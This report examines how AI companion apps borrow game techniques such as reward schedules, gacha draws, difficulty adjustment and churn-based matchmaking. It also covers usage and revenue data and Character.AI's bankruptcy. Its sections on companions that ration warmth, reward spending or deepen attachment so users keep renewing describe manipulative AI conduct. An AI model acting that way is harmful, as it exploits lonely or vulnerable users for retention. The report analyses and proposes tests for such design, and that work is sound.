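# Game Engagement Techniques in AI Companions: Mechanisms, Evidence and Rules

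## AI companions and the game techniques at issue

An AI companion is a chatbot that its maker designs or markets to sustain a simulated personal relationship with its user. The user picks a ready-made character or builds one, then talks with it over days or months as they would with a friend or partner. Many of these apps also resemble mobile games, with levels, daily bonuses and virtual coins. Game studios have spent decades learning what keeps people playing, and some companion makers come from those studios. Two questions are much less settled than one would think from the public argument about companions: whether the same methods work when the main activity is a conversation, and whether they harm people when they do.

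AI companions are older than the current generation of chatbots. Replika, one of the early apps, was about three years old when it gained half a million downloads in April 2020, during the pandemic. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026), a Trinity College Dublin audit of five companion apps, cites a count of 16 active apps in 2022, 86 in 2024 and 337 in July 2025.

People also confide in general assistants such as ChatGPT, so companion apps differ mostly in what their makers are selling. HiWaifu, one of the apps that Rauh and colleagues examined, advertises a "Friend, Romantic Partner, Virtual Wife, or Loving Boyfriend". Companion apps also let the user set a character's looks, age, life story and sometimes its "thoughts", which general assistants rarely offer to the same degree. The analytics firm Appfigures, whose figures Appetizer Mobile (2025) republished, similarly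 defines a companion app as one where the user talks with synthetic characters that are supposed to have a personality. The boundary is unclear, however. Character.AI, probably the best-known product in the field, described itself to a bankruptcy court as an "entertainment platform", but Appetizer Mobile lists it among the popular companions.

### Who uses them

Character.AI gave two very different user counts in court filings made on the same day in October 2026. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, swore that the service has about 12 million monthly active users, who spend an average of about 120 minutes a day on it (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*). A footnote in another filing put current and past users together at about 163 million (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*). Only the 12 million figure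 measures present use. Other companies' headline totals deserve the same suspicion, since few of those companies have had to give theirs under oath.

Character.AI's average of 120 minutes a day is roughly five times the figure for ChatGPT, which Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) puts at about 22 minutes, based on a panel of US devices. The two figures come from different methods and populations, so the ratio is imprecise, but those differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Adams also did not say whether the 120 minutes dates from before or after Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat, which it did by 25 November 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

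Character.AI may no longer be the largest companion app. *7月海外AI应用市场分析* (2026), a market review on the Chinese news portal 中华网, puts Talkie above 30 million monthly users in July 2026, but it is a commercial article and a weak source. For teenagers, the usual reference is Robb and Mann's 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17. According to Rauh and colleagues' summary, 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one regularly. The survey predates Character.AI's ban on chats for minors, and the figures may have changed since.

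### How the apps earn money

Companion apps have four main sources of income, and most combine several. A subscription unlocks longer memory, better models, or voice and images. In-app currency is virtual money that the user buys or earns and spends on gifts, outfits or extra messages. It makes the real price harder to see and tends to leave the user with a small unspent balance. Some apps sell chance purchases, where the user pays for a random draw, and some show advertisements.

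The market for AI companions is small by the standards of consumer AI but growing quickly. Appfigures, an analytics firm, estimated that companion apps took in $82 million on mobile in the first half of 2025. DigitalToday reported Sensor Tower's finding that their in-app purchase revenue rose about 30% in the first quarter of 2026 from the previous quarter, the fastest growth of any type of generative AI app. PolyBuzz and Chai led by revenue, followed by the Korean app Zeta. In-app purchase figures leave out advertising, which matters more for companion apps than elsewhere in AI. *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026), written for Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in Character.AI, notes that essentially all consumer AI revenue so far has come from subscriptions and usage charges. At Character.AI, however, monthly advertising revenue grew from about $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5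 million in August 2026, when subscriptions brought in $2.8 million.

Very heavy use did not make Character.AI a viable business. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing the news site 404 Media, puts Character.AI's computing spending at $56.1 million from January to August 2026, or about $7 million a month. With 12 million users, the company brought in roughly 44 cents per user each month and spent 58 cents on computing, before salaries and lawyers.

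On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in the US, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes the company as blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Families had sued it over the suicides and self-harm of teenage users. On 2 December, the Character.AI Team (2026) announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for the consumer platform with a bid of just over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this was cash. Disney won a separate $20 million licence to some of the technology, but not the app.

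The sale still needs a judge's approval at a hearing due on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects the sale to close around the end of the month. Attorneys general from 42 states have objected over the privacy of chat histories. The News International reports that roughly 21 million US accounts are at issue, more than 2 million of them belonging to minors. The company says no under-18 account will pass to the buyer.

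### Measuring use

This report uses four terms throughout. *Engagement* is measured use, such as messages sent, minutes spent or sessions opened, and does not measure benefit. *Retention* is the share of users who return after a given time. *Churn* is when users stop using a product, under some stated definition. An *A/B test* is a randomised comparison of two versions of a product on its real users.

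Suppose 1,000 people install a companion app on 1 June. If 260 of them open it on 2 June, day-1 retention is 26%. If 120 open it on 8 June, day-7 retention is 12%. These are ordinary numbers for a mobile app, in line with the benchmarks in Zhu's *Retention in an AI Companion Game Deconstructed*. Zhu co-founded the companion game Bside and, citing internal data, claims about 60% day-1 and 25% day-7 retention for it. If churn means 30 days without activity, and only 60 of the original 1,000 open the app at any time in July, then 940 have churned by the end of that month, or 94%. Retention and churn figures need to come with their definitions, because a user who skipped 8 June and came back on the 10th counts against day-7 retention but has not churned.

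Engagement averages can also mislead because they rise when light users leave. Suppose the 120 people active on 8 June send 3,600 messages, an average of 30 each. If the 60 lightest users, who send five each, then leave, the other 60 still send 3,300. The average rises to 55, although nobody is writing more and the app has lost half its active users. An average like Character.AI's two hours a day covers only the people who still use the app.

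In an A/B test, the operator randomly assigns new users to version A or version B, say 10,000 to each. If 1,200 return on day 7 under A and 1,300 under B, retention is 12% for A and 13% for B. Two identical versions would produce a gap at least that wide only about 3% of the time, so the operator can be fairly confident that B affected retention. With 1,000 users in each group, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about half the time. Large companies can therefore detect effects that a university laboratory with a few hundred volunteers would miss. The test doesn't measure whether the extra hundred people are better off for having returned.

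### What the operator wants from the user

Every reply from an AI companion costs its operator money for computing, while scrolling a feed costs the feed's operator almost nothing. If a subscriber pays $10 a month and each exchange of messages costs 0.2 cents, the operator keeps $8 at 1,000 exchanges a month and loses $2 at 6,000. The operator therefore earns the most from subscribers who renew every month but don't talk very much.

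The common claim that advertising makes a company maximise time spent is true of AI companions only when an advertisement pays more than the conversation around it costs. Suppose a free user sees one advertisement every ten exchanges, and those ten exchanges cost the operator 2 cents. If the advertisement pays 3 cents, the operator earns a cent on every ten exchanges and wants the conversation to go on as long as possible. If it pays 1 cent, the operator loses a cent on every ten exchanges and would rather the user left or subscribed. The claim would be true more often if computing were cheaper.

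Character.AI's advertising revenue in August 2026 was a little over a third of its average monthly computing bill. That bill also covers paying subscribers and work on the models, so we can't use it to work out how much one more chat with a free user earned or lost.

Subscriptions can still be harmful. The business depends on people not cancelling, and a user who feels that leaving would hurt the character is likely to renew. This gives the company more reason to deepen attachment and discourage users from leaving than to increase the minutes they spend in the app. A company that also has a free tier may want free users to talk a great deal, so that they hit a limit and pay. Zhu, writing as an insider, explains that chat is the costliest part of the product to scale, because its cost rises with the behaviour the designer is trying to encourage. Bside relies instead on posts that the character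 makes while the user is away, which cost a fraction as much as a conversation.

### The techniques

A *reward schedule* is the rule for when an action earns a reward. Slot machines use a *variable-ratio schedule*, in which the reward comes after an unpredictable number of actions, so the next pull might always pay out.

*Dynamic difficulty adjustment* automatically changes a game's difficulty in response to a player's performance or predicted behaviour. A racing game may slow its computer-driven cars after a player loses several times, or a puzzle game may give an easier level to someone who seems about to quit.

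*Flow* is absorbed concentration on an activity. Psychologists usually link it to clear goals, quick feedback and a challenge that matches the person's skill. Game designers try to produce it by keeping the player between boredom and frustration.

A *loot box* is an in-app purchase whose contents are decided by chance. "Gacha" refers to the character or card draws common in mobile games, and at least one companion app, Linky, has them. A *dark pattern* is an interface design that steers users to act in the operator's interest and against their own. Rauh and colleagues adapt their definition from Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer, without any requirement that the designer intended this effect. The design must still work against the user's interest, so a daily bonus that people enjoy and can ignore would not qualify, even if it greatly increases retention.

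### A conversation has no score

The main reason to doubt that findings about games apply to AI companions is that conversations, unlike games, have no goals and no winning or losing unless a designer adds them.

Each technique is hard to apply to chat for a different reason. A slot machine's reward is a payout that anyone can count, but a companion's reward could be any reply, an affectionate reply or a funny one. Researchers can't test the claim that a companion uses a variable-ratio schedule until they specify which replies count as rewards. Difficulty adjustment requires something a person can fail at, and a conversation with a character that agrees with the user offers few ways to fail. Flow may apply better, since people do become absorbed in conversation, but most small talk lacks a clear goal and a challenge matched to skill, two of flow's usual conditions.

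Some games, such as *Animal Crossing*, have no fixed goal either, and a user who role-plays a detective story with a companion does have one. The contrast is therefore one of degree, but it still helps to separate two things that the phrase "gamified companion" covers. The first is the game that a designer builds around the conversation, with relationship levels, daily coins and card draws. These techniques are the same as those in other games, so research on games applies fairly directly. The second is the conversation itself. A warm message after a long silence might work like a reward or like a message from a friend, and research on games is only a guide to what to look for.

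Bside is an extreme case of the first. In July 2026, 41% of its monthly active players never opened chat and instead dressed their characters and sent them on adventures. Zhu also found that players were 5.4 percentage points more likely to return a week after a day with an adventure than a week after a day with a chat. Zhu concedes that this is only a correlation, because adventures attract players who were already invested. The result is roughly what one would expect from a product with built-in games, and it is weak evidence about apps that offer little besides chat.

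### What each kind of evidence can answer

An AI companion might send "I missed you" after a user has been away for a day. Researchers can use theory from psychology and game design to explain why the message might bring the user back, and to identify what pattern of behaviour would count against that explanation. They can also audit the app by installing it and recording what it does. An audit can show whether and how soon the app sends the message, but not how the message affects users.

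A company's A/B test can show whether the message raises day-7 retention, using more real users than any outside researcher could recruit. But companies choose which tests to publish, and they rarely measure well-being. Academic trials do measure it, for example by randomly assigning people to a companion with or without such messages and asking about loneliness a month later. These trials usually have far fewer participants, who know they are in a study.

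Surveys can estimate how many users report *compulsive use* (use that a person struggles to control and that continues despite harm) or *emotional dependence* (relying on a companion for emotional support so much that it causes distress or displaces other relationships). They have difficulty showing whether companions make people lonely or lonely people seek out companions. Interviews and court cases show in detail what happened to particular people, but not how common those experiences are. Unlike the other methods, studies of existing laws, most of them on loot boxes so far, examine whether companies comply and whether anything changes for users when they do.

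## Reward schedules in theory and in conversation

The standard work on reward schedules, Ferster and Skinner's *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), describes pigeons pecking a lit key for grain. Ferster and Skinner recorded about a quarter of a billion responses over 70,000 hours. They found that the rule for delivering grain affected how fast a bird pecked, when it paused and how long it kept pecking after the grain stopped.

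A ratio schedule rewards an animal after a certain number of actions, while an interval schedule rewards the first action after a certain time has passed since the last reward. Either kind can be fixed or variable. A bird on a fixed ratio of 100 gets grain for every hundredth peck, while on a variable ratio of 100 the number of pecks required changes unpredictably around that average. A fixed interval of five minutes rewards the first peck made at least five minutes after the last reward, and on a variable interval the wait changes. The two limiting cases are continuous reinforcement, in which every action earns a reward, and extinction, in which the rewards stop.

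Unpredictability matters even when the average number of pecks per reward stays the same. On a large fixed ratio, a peck made just after a reward is never rewarded, and birds learn to pause at that point. Ferster and Skinner moved a bird from a variable ratio, which rewarded it after an average of 360 pecks, to a fixed ratio, which rewarded it after exactly 360. By the third session it was pausing after most rewards, and in the last 70 minutes it pecked only 250 times. The long pauses went away when they restored the variable schedule.

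Birds also tend to peck faster on ratio schedules than on interval schedules, possibly because a fast bird on a ratio schedule earns more grain, and the extra grain keeps it pecking. To test this, Ferster and Skinner linked two boxes so that whenever one bird earned grain on a variable-ratio schedule, the second bird's next peck also earned grain. This put the second bird on a variable-interval schedule with the same frequency of reward. By the fourth session the first bird was averaging two to three pecks a second and the second slightly under one. Ferster and Skinner attributed the difference to timing, since rewards tend to arrive during fast bursts on a ratio schedule and after a pause on an interval schedule. But the result appeared in only one of the two pairs they tested. In the other pair, the ratio bird nearly stopped pecking, and after a fresh start the two birds pecked at about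 the same rate.

### Prediction error

A common mathematical account treats learning as the correction of a prediction. Let V be the reward that a learner expects from an action, and r the reward that actually follows. After each trial the learner applies the rule

V ← V + α(r − V)

The term r − V is the prediction error. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one outcome moves the expectation V. *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales*, a study of monkeys, used this rule with V starting at 0. If α = 0.2 and r is 1 for a reward and 0 for none, six trials might go as follows.

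| Trial | r | V before | Prediction error | V after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.00 | +1.00 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.20 | +0.80 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.36 | −0.36 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.29 | +0.71 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.43 | −0.43 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.34 | −0.34 | 0.28 |

If every trial brought a reward, V would reach 0.99 after 20 trials and the error would almost vanish. If only half did, at random, V would hover around 0.5 and each trial would still produce an error of about 0.5, positive or negative. Dopamine neurons appear to follow a similar pattern. According to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, they become more active when a reward is better than predicted, become less active when it is worse, and do not respond when it is fully predicted.

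### Why partial reward fades slowly

Experiments usually find that behaviour lasts longer after rewards stop if it was rewarded only some of the time. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect, and *Avian Emotions*, a review of research on birds, describes it as ubiquitous across species and conditions. The simple rule predicts the opposite. A learner who always got a reward starts extinction with V near 1 and needs 11 unrewarded trials for V to fall below 0.1, while a learner who got one half the time starts near 0.5 and needs only eight.

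One explanation is that partial reward makes it hard to notice when rewards have ended, as *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* points out. Someone who always got a reward knows after one miss that something has changed. For someone who got a reward half the time, it takes five misses in a row before the streak would have less than a 5% chance under the old schedule. With a one-in-ten chance of reward, it takes 29.

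Two older theories, summarised in *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, explain persistence by what the animal learns when its responses go unrewarded. In frustration theory, it learns to keep responding while it anticipates disappointment, and in sequential theory, it learns that a run of unrewarded responses tends to come before a reward. Lowe, Almér and colleagues (2017), in *Affective–associative two-process theory*, describe a third approach, which counts the expected rewards that fail to arrive instead of the responses. Two of Ferster and Skinner's records happen to fit this approach well. After a variable ratio of 110, a bird made about 3,000 more pecks at its old speed, and after a variable ratio of 173 the figure was about 5,000. These counts correspond to about 27 and 29 missing rewards.

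Variable-ratio rewards produce fast responding while they last. Once rewards stop, the behaviour usually outlasts behaviour trained with continuous reward, but it isn't the most persistent, contrary to a common claim. Ferster and Skinner described extinction after variable ratios as "fairly rapid". Their birds kept up the old rate for a few thousand pecks and then mostly stopped. After a variable-interval schedule, one bird made 18,000 pecks at a gradually falling rate.

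The extinction effect is also less reliable when the same individual experiences both kinds of reward. Lowe and colleagues discuss an experiment by Svartdal in which people entered button sequences and learned whether they were correct. A coloured light showed which of two feedback schedules applied. Partial feedback produced more persistence, as expected, when each group had only one schedule, but when the same people alternated between the two, the better-rewarded behaviour lasted longer. Other experiments of this kind, including one with rats, found the usual effect. These conflicting results matter for companion apps because a single user may get a guaranteed gift every morning and an uncertain card draw every evening.

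### A chance draw

A paid draw with fixed odds is the clearest example of a ratio schedule in a companion app. *A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules* defines a random-ratio schedule as one in which every response has the same probability q of earning a reward, so a reward takes 1/q responses on average. If each draw has a 1% chance of producing a rare card, getting one takes 100 draws on average.

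A card with a 1% chance per draw takes 100 draws on average, which users can easily mistake for a guarantee. The chance of missing it on all 100 draws is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Half of all users get the card within 69 draws, but about one in twenty needs roughly 300 or more. Past misses don't improve the odds, so a user who has already missed 100 times still needs another 100 draws on average.

Many games add a guarantee. Suppose the 90th draw always produces the card if the first 89 have failed. The average number of draws is then

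(1 − 0.99⁹⁰) / 0.01 ≈ 60

At $2 a draw, the guarantee lowers the average cost from $200 to about $119 and caps it at $180. About 41% of users reach the guaranteed draw.

The guarantee protects users from the worst losses, but it also gives them a good reason to continue. After 60 misses, a user without a guarantee is no closer to the card, while a user with one needs at most 30 more draws, and 26 on average. Stopping at that point means giving up valuable progress, especially if the count resets when the card leaves the shop. The schedule begins as a variable ratio and becomes more like a fixed ratio as the 90th draw approaches. Ferster and Skinner's variable ratios also had a ceiling. On the schedule that averaged 360 pecks per reward, no reward took more than 720.

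### Matching schedules to companion features

The table gives the closest match for six features of companion apps.

| Feature | Action | Reward | Closest schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily login gift | Opening the app | Virtual coins | Fixed interval |
| Relationship level | Sending messages or finishing tasks | A new level and what it unlocks | Fixed ratio |
| Paid image or card draw | Paying for a draw | A rare card, or an image the user likes | Variable ratio |
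| Regenerate button | Asking for a different reply | A reply the user prefers | Variable ratio |
| Unprompted message | None, or checking the app | The message | None, or variable interval |
| Varying warmth | Sending a message | An affectionate reply | Depends on what changes the warmth |

A daily gift rewards users only for the first time they open the app each day. It should therefore improve retention without making conversations much longer, which suits an operator that pays for every reply. It differs from a laboratory fixed-interval schedule because the user can check a clock and an unclaimed gift may disappear.

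Relationship levels should make users pause, and probably close the app, just after each promotion, when the next reward is furthest away. Ferster and Skinner had to raise the number of pecks per reward in steps, because a bird that went straight from continuous reward to a large ratio stopped pecking. A designer who makes each level harder to reach than the last is doing roughly the same thing. The comparison is weaker when users can't see the rule for advancing. Rauh and colleagues saw Paradot raise the user's level suddenly and without explanation, which for the user is closer to a variable schedule.

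The regenerate button is probably the closest thing to a slot machine in the conversation. Each press is quick and easy to count, and the user can't predict the next reply. Unlike a slot machine player, however, the user decides what counts as a win, and may become harder to please after a few good replies. Researchers could test the comparison by asking users to rate each reply and checking whether their presses follow the ratings. Someone who presses until a reply is good enough and then carries on talking is using the button as an editing tool. Evidence that people keep pressing after getting a reply they like would support the slot-machine comparison.

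Unprompted messages fit the theory of reward schedules less well than people tend to assume. A message that arrives whatever the user does isn't earned by any action, and *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* reports that pigeons trained to peck generally stop when grain comes regardless of pecking. An "I missed you" sent after a day's absence fits even less well, because it follows the user staying away. If the message itself were the reward, it should teach people to stay away more.

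It makes more sense to treat the notification as a signal that opening the app will now bring a reward. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* gives a version of prediction error that can represent this, r + γV′ − V, where V′ is the value of the next situation and γ discounts it for delay. Suppose a user expects little from the next minute (V = 0.1), but a notification leads to a chat worth 0.8, with γ at 0.9. Before the user has read a word (r = 0), the notification produces an error of 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.62. With notifications off, the user has to check, and messages that arrive at unpredictable times put checking on a variable interval, the schedule after which the pigeon's pecking faded most slowly. Turning notifications off could therefore reduce prompts and still leave a durable habit of checking.

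Varying warmth could match almost any reward schedule. A character that becomes affectionate after an unpredictable number of messages follows a variable-ratio schedule, and one whose mood changes with the time of day is closer to an interval schedule. Affection that follows only certain actions may teach the user to do them more often. Rauh and colleagues describe Replika's avatar expressing positive sentiments when users buy things for it. If it does so every time, this is continuous reinforcement of spending.

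### Designed schedules and ordinary randomness

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same message can get an affectionate reply one day and a flat one the next without the operator planning it. A designed schedule exists only when someone has chosen a rule that ties the reward to the user's actions, elapsed time or payment. Users may respond the same way to random variation and to a designed schedule, but the difference matters when deciding whether the operator is responsible and what a regulator could ask it to change.

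An outside tester can look for a rule by sending the same messages from many fresh accounts and having people score the replies without knowing which condition each came from. Suppose 20% of replies to ordinary messages are very warm, compared with 60% of replies to a goodbye. With a hundred trials of each, chance would not explain the gap. This would show that warmth depends on the user leaving, but not that anyone intended it, because the model might be reacting to the word "goodbye" as a person would. It would be better evidence of design if warmth changed with something the model has no conversational reason to react to, such as whether the account's free trial is about to end.

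If each reply independently has a 20% chance of being very warm, about 11% of ten-reply stretches will contain no very warm reply. If every one of several hundred separate stretches contained one, the app would probably have a hidden guarantee like the one on the 90th draw.

In an intermediate case, a company trains its model on the replies that kept earlier users talking. The model could then learn to vary its warmth in whatever way brings people back, even if no employee wrote or noticed the rule. An inspector who searched the app's code for a schedule would find nothing, so the fresh-account test would be more useful.

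### The companion that is always warm

Many companions don't ration affection. Rauh and colleagues found expressions of openness, vulnerability and pining from the start of conversations in all five apps they examined. If every message gets a warm reply, the schedule is continuous reinforcement, and the comparison with a slot machine fails. The prediction-error rule adds another problem for the comparison, because a user who fully expects warmth learns nothing new from receiving it.

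One reply is that the reward includes more than warmth. Two equally affectionate messages can differ in how funny or surprising they are, or in whether the character has remembered something important. This is plausible, but if any pleasing difference between messages counts as a variable reward, then talking to a friend or reading a novel also provides variable rewards.

A better reply is that heavy use doesn't require a variable schedule. Continuous reward can maintain behaviour for as long as the reward continues, and a companion, unlike a laboratory feeder, doesn't ever have to run out. Users may also return for reasons that have little to do with schedules. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes a loop in which emotional reliance sustains use and can escalate into addictive patterns, and such a loop doesn't require unpredictability.

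The objection therefore holds against the claim that constant affection works like a slot machine, but not against the claim that it can keep people talking. When the expected reward V is near 1, a suddenly cold reply produces an error of almost −1, the largest negative error the rule allows. So an update that changes a character's personality should upset users of a reliably warm companion more than users of an erratic one.

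### Animals working for food

Ferster and Skinner kept their pigeons hungry, below their normal weight, and each reward was about a quarter of a gram of grain. People talking to an AI companion aren't short of food, can do something else, and can tell themselves that they are wasting their time. *Reinforcement Contingency Learning in Children with ADHD* notes that researchers have tested the partial reinforcement extinction effect mainly in animals. Even for gambling, where the theory seems to fit best, *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* cites the judgement that the evidence is sparse.

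Human experiments suggest that the theory applies under some conditions. In *Human free-operant performance varies with a concurrent task*, Reed (2020) had 40 students press a space bar for points. Each press deducted one point and had a 1-in-10, 1-in-30 or 1-in-60 chance of earning 60. Half of the students also had to count backwards aloud in sevens. These distracted students pressed fastest at 1 in 30, the same hump-shaped pattern that animals show. The others pressed most at 1 in 10 and least at 1 in 60, which was sensible because a press gained five points on average at 1 in 10 and nothing at 1 in 60. In another experiment, distracted students also pressed faster on ratio schedules than on interval schedules with equal rates of reward, as the first pair of linked pigeons had.

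Reed concludes that people have both a fairly mechanical way of responding and a deliberate one, and that the deliberate one dominates when they have attention to spare. If so, the animal findings should apply better to someone tapping through card draws in front of the television than to someone composing a long message about their day. Conversation might itself be a distraction, because it takes up the language and attention that people use to work out what they are doing, but Reed's experiments don't test that. They also used ten-minute sessions, and the first experiment excluded volunteers who scored high for depression, because earlier work had found that such people respond to schedules differently. The results may therefore be a poor guide to depressed users, who are one of the main groups of concern in the debate about companions.

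Loneliness may affect companion users as hunger affected the pigeons. If so, people should message a companion less after spending time with friends. A test of this would have to run for more than an evening, because feeding a pigeon just before a variable-interval session had surprisingly little effect on its pecking.

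## Difficulty adjustment and flow in theory and in conversation

Difficulty adjustment changes how hard a player has to work for a reward, usually without the player being told, whereas a reward schedule determines when the reward comes. Designers mostly defend difficulty adjustment as a way to keep a game enjoyable, but it can also keep people from leaving, and the two aims can conflict.

### The adjustment loop

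In *Exploring Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Videogames*, Sepulveda, Besoain and Barriga (2020) describe a basic loop in which the game records a few measures of how the player is doing, compares them with what a typical player would have managed by then, adjusts the difficulty and measures again. Three to five measures are usually enough. For Pac-Man, they might include how often the player hits a wall or changes direction.

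One formula for adjusting difficulty divides the player's performance by the expected performance, so a score near 1 means the difficulty is about right. Suppose typical players in a game like Pac-Man eat 100 pellets in the first minute, and the designer accepts scores from 0.8 to 1.2. A player who eats 70 scores 0.7, so the game slows the ghosts. If the player scores 0.9 in the next minute, the ghosts' speed stays the same, and if the score jumps to 1.3, the game speeds them up again.

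Some games adjust their difficulty before a player gets into trouble. When a player with 40% health approaches a new area, the game can estimate how much damage the enemies there will do and weaken them before the player arrives.

Sepulveda and colleagues consider hiding the change the hardest part. They recommend making it while the player's character is dead or the scene is changing. Mi and Gao (2025), in *Engagement-Oriented Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment*, similarly warn against altering the player's visible statistics. Players presumably value a victory less if they know the game arranged it.

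### Matching skill or preventing churn

Difficulty adjustment traditionally aims to match the challenge to the player's skill. The alternative is to predict churn and make whatever change lowers it. Frustrated and bored players tend to quit, so the two objectives often lead to the same adjustments. But *Predicting Game Engagement and Difficulty Using AI Players* (2021) notes that the relationship between difficulty and engagement is hard to determine, and cites an educational game in which engagement was higher when the difficulty was lower.

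Mi and Gao's system has the second objective and tracks playing time instead of skill. It treats the game as too hard if playing time keeps falling during a single challenge, and as too easy if it keeps falling from one challenge to the next. One hundred people played seven games with and without the system over six weeks, and average playing time and engagement scores were higher with the system in all seven. However, the participants were volunteers who had agreed to play every version of every game, so the experiment can't show whether the system would stop ordinary players from quitting.

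Electronic Arts (EA), a large game publisher, has used a related method on real customers. *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (2017) describes a method that models a player's progress as moves through a graph and adjusts the difficulty to keep the player in it as long as possible. In several EA games, engagement rose by up to 9%, with a neutral effect on revenue.

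### Choosing opponents to reduce churn

In a game between two people, the difficulty depends mostly on the opponent. Online games usually pair players of similar skill, but Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017), in *EOMM*, proposed pairing them to minimise total predicted churn. Using data from a popular EA game, they found that how many players stopped playing for at least seven days after a match depended heavily on their last three results.

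| Last three results, oldest first | Share who stopped playing |
|---|---|
| Loss, loss, win | 2.6–2.7% |
| Win, win, win | 3.7% |
| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Loss, loss, loss | 5.1% |

A win after two losses was safer than a third win in a row. The safest group also included three draws in a row and a few other sequences that ended in a win.

The method first uses skill ratings to estimate how likely each result of a possible match is. It then estimates both players' churn risks after each result, and averages:

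R(i, j) = Σ P(o) × [cᵢ(o) + cⱼ(o)]

Here P(o) is the probability of result o, and cᵢ(o) and cⱼ(o) are the two players' churn risks after that result. Once every possible pair has a value of R, an algorithm finds the set of pairs with the lowest total R.

Suppose Ana and Ben are strong players who have just lost twice, and Cem and Dee are weaker players who have just won twice. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that no game is drawn, a strong player beats a weaker one 90% of the time, and churn depends only on a player's last three results. Churn is 2.7% for players who win after two losses.

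Equal-skill matching pairs Ana with Ben and Cem with Dee. Whoever wins the first match, the two risks add up to 2.7 + 5.1 = 7.8 percentage points. The second match gives 3.7 + 4.9 = 8.6, for a total of 16.4.

Another option is to pair Ana with Cem and Ben with Dee. If Ana wins, the risks add up to 2.7 + 4.9 = 7.6, and if Cem wins they add up to 5.1 + 3.7 = 8.8. The weighted average is 0.9 × 7.6 + 0.1 × 8.8 = 7.72. The other match has the same average, so the total is 15.44. In a thousand such groups of four, about 154 players would stop instead of 164.

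The improvement leaves Cem and Dee worse off. Each had an even chance of winning and a churn risk of 4.3%. Now they will probably lose, and their risk rises to about 4.8%. The system still selects these matches because the risk for Ana and Ben falls by more, from 3.9% to about 2.9%. Minimising total churn can therefore mean giving some players a match that suits them less well.

Chen and colleagues also worked out that, if churn depends only on the latest result, equal-skill matching is best when a win and a loss together carry more churn risk than two draws, because close matches produce more draws. It is the worst method when two draws carry more risk. This argument assumes that evenly matched players draw more often, but in EA's data about 20% of matches were draws whatever the skill gap, so any advantage from the choice of matching method in that game had to come from the players' histories.

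Chen and colleagues measured the paper's gains in simulation. They built their models from 36.9 million real matches and then simulated players being paired, playing and quitting. In pools of 200 to 500 players, their method kept about 0.7% more players per round than equal-skill matching did, but in pools of 100 it kept fewer. They calculated that 0.7% would compound to 15% over 20 rounds, although each simulated round started with a fresh sample of players.

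A more serious problem is that the simulation used the same churn model to pair players and to determine who quit. It could show that the algorithm exploits the model's predictions, but not that real players behave as the model predicts. The result is good evidence that a company could build such a system, but no evidence that EA ran one. Chen and colleagues add that an operator could replace churn with another target, such as playing time or spending.

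### The conditions for flow

Much of the appeal of matching challenge to skill comes from the idea of flow, which the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi introduced in 1975. He eventually listed nine features of flow. *A Scoping Review of Flow Research* (Peifer, Wolters and colleagues, 2022) describes a later division that treats clear goals, clear feedback and matched challenge as preconditions, and the rest as the experience itself. In flow, people concentrate fully and act without having to think about what they are doing. They feel in control, stop being self-conscious, lose their sense of time, and do the activity for its own sake.

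Salisbury and Tomlinson show in *Reconciling Csikszentmihalyi’s Broader Flow Theory With Meaning and Value in Digital Games* that a difficult level of a shooting game can meet all of these conditions. But they complain that designers borrowed the balance of challenge and skill and ignored most of what Csikszentmihalyi wrote about meaning. He believed that people could find flow in gambling or violence, but that such episodes did not add up to lasting satisfaction. In interviews, some game players also regretted the hours they had spent absorbed. Salisbury and Tomlinson call this "bad flow" and propose a tenth condition, that the person values the experience.

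The tenth condition helps to separate absorption from benefit, but it makes flow depend on a judgement that people may change. Two hours with a companion could count as flow that night but not the next morning, if the person had changed their mind about it. It seems simpler to treat flow as a kind of absorption and ask separately whether it did the person any good.

Researchers don't agree on how to measure flow. *A critique of the Dispositional Flow Scale-2 (DFS-2) and Flow State Scale-2* cites an analysis that found 24 different working definitions in 42 articles. Anyone who claims that an app produces flow should therefore say which definition they are using.

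### The machine zone and dark flow

Slot machines and video poker absorb some people so completely that they seem to be in flow. In *Gambled Away*, heavy gamblers in Las Vegas told the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll about a "zone" in which time, money and other people stopped mattering. One of them, Julie, said, "It's not about winning, it's about continuing to play." A big win could be unwelcome, because the player had to stop while the machine paid out. Another gambler bought cigarettes and a large bottle of Pepsi beforehand so that waitresses wouldn't interrupt her.

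According to MIT News' *Understanding gambling addiction*, newer gambling machines deliver frequent small wins instead of rare large ones, which suits players who dislike interruptions. Princeton University Press, which published Schüll's book on the subject, says the industry designs for maximum "time on device". Schüll's interviews explain what some compulsive gamblers are looking for, but not how ordinary players feel, and *MIT News* reports that only 1 to 2% of Americans have a gambling disorder.

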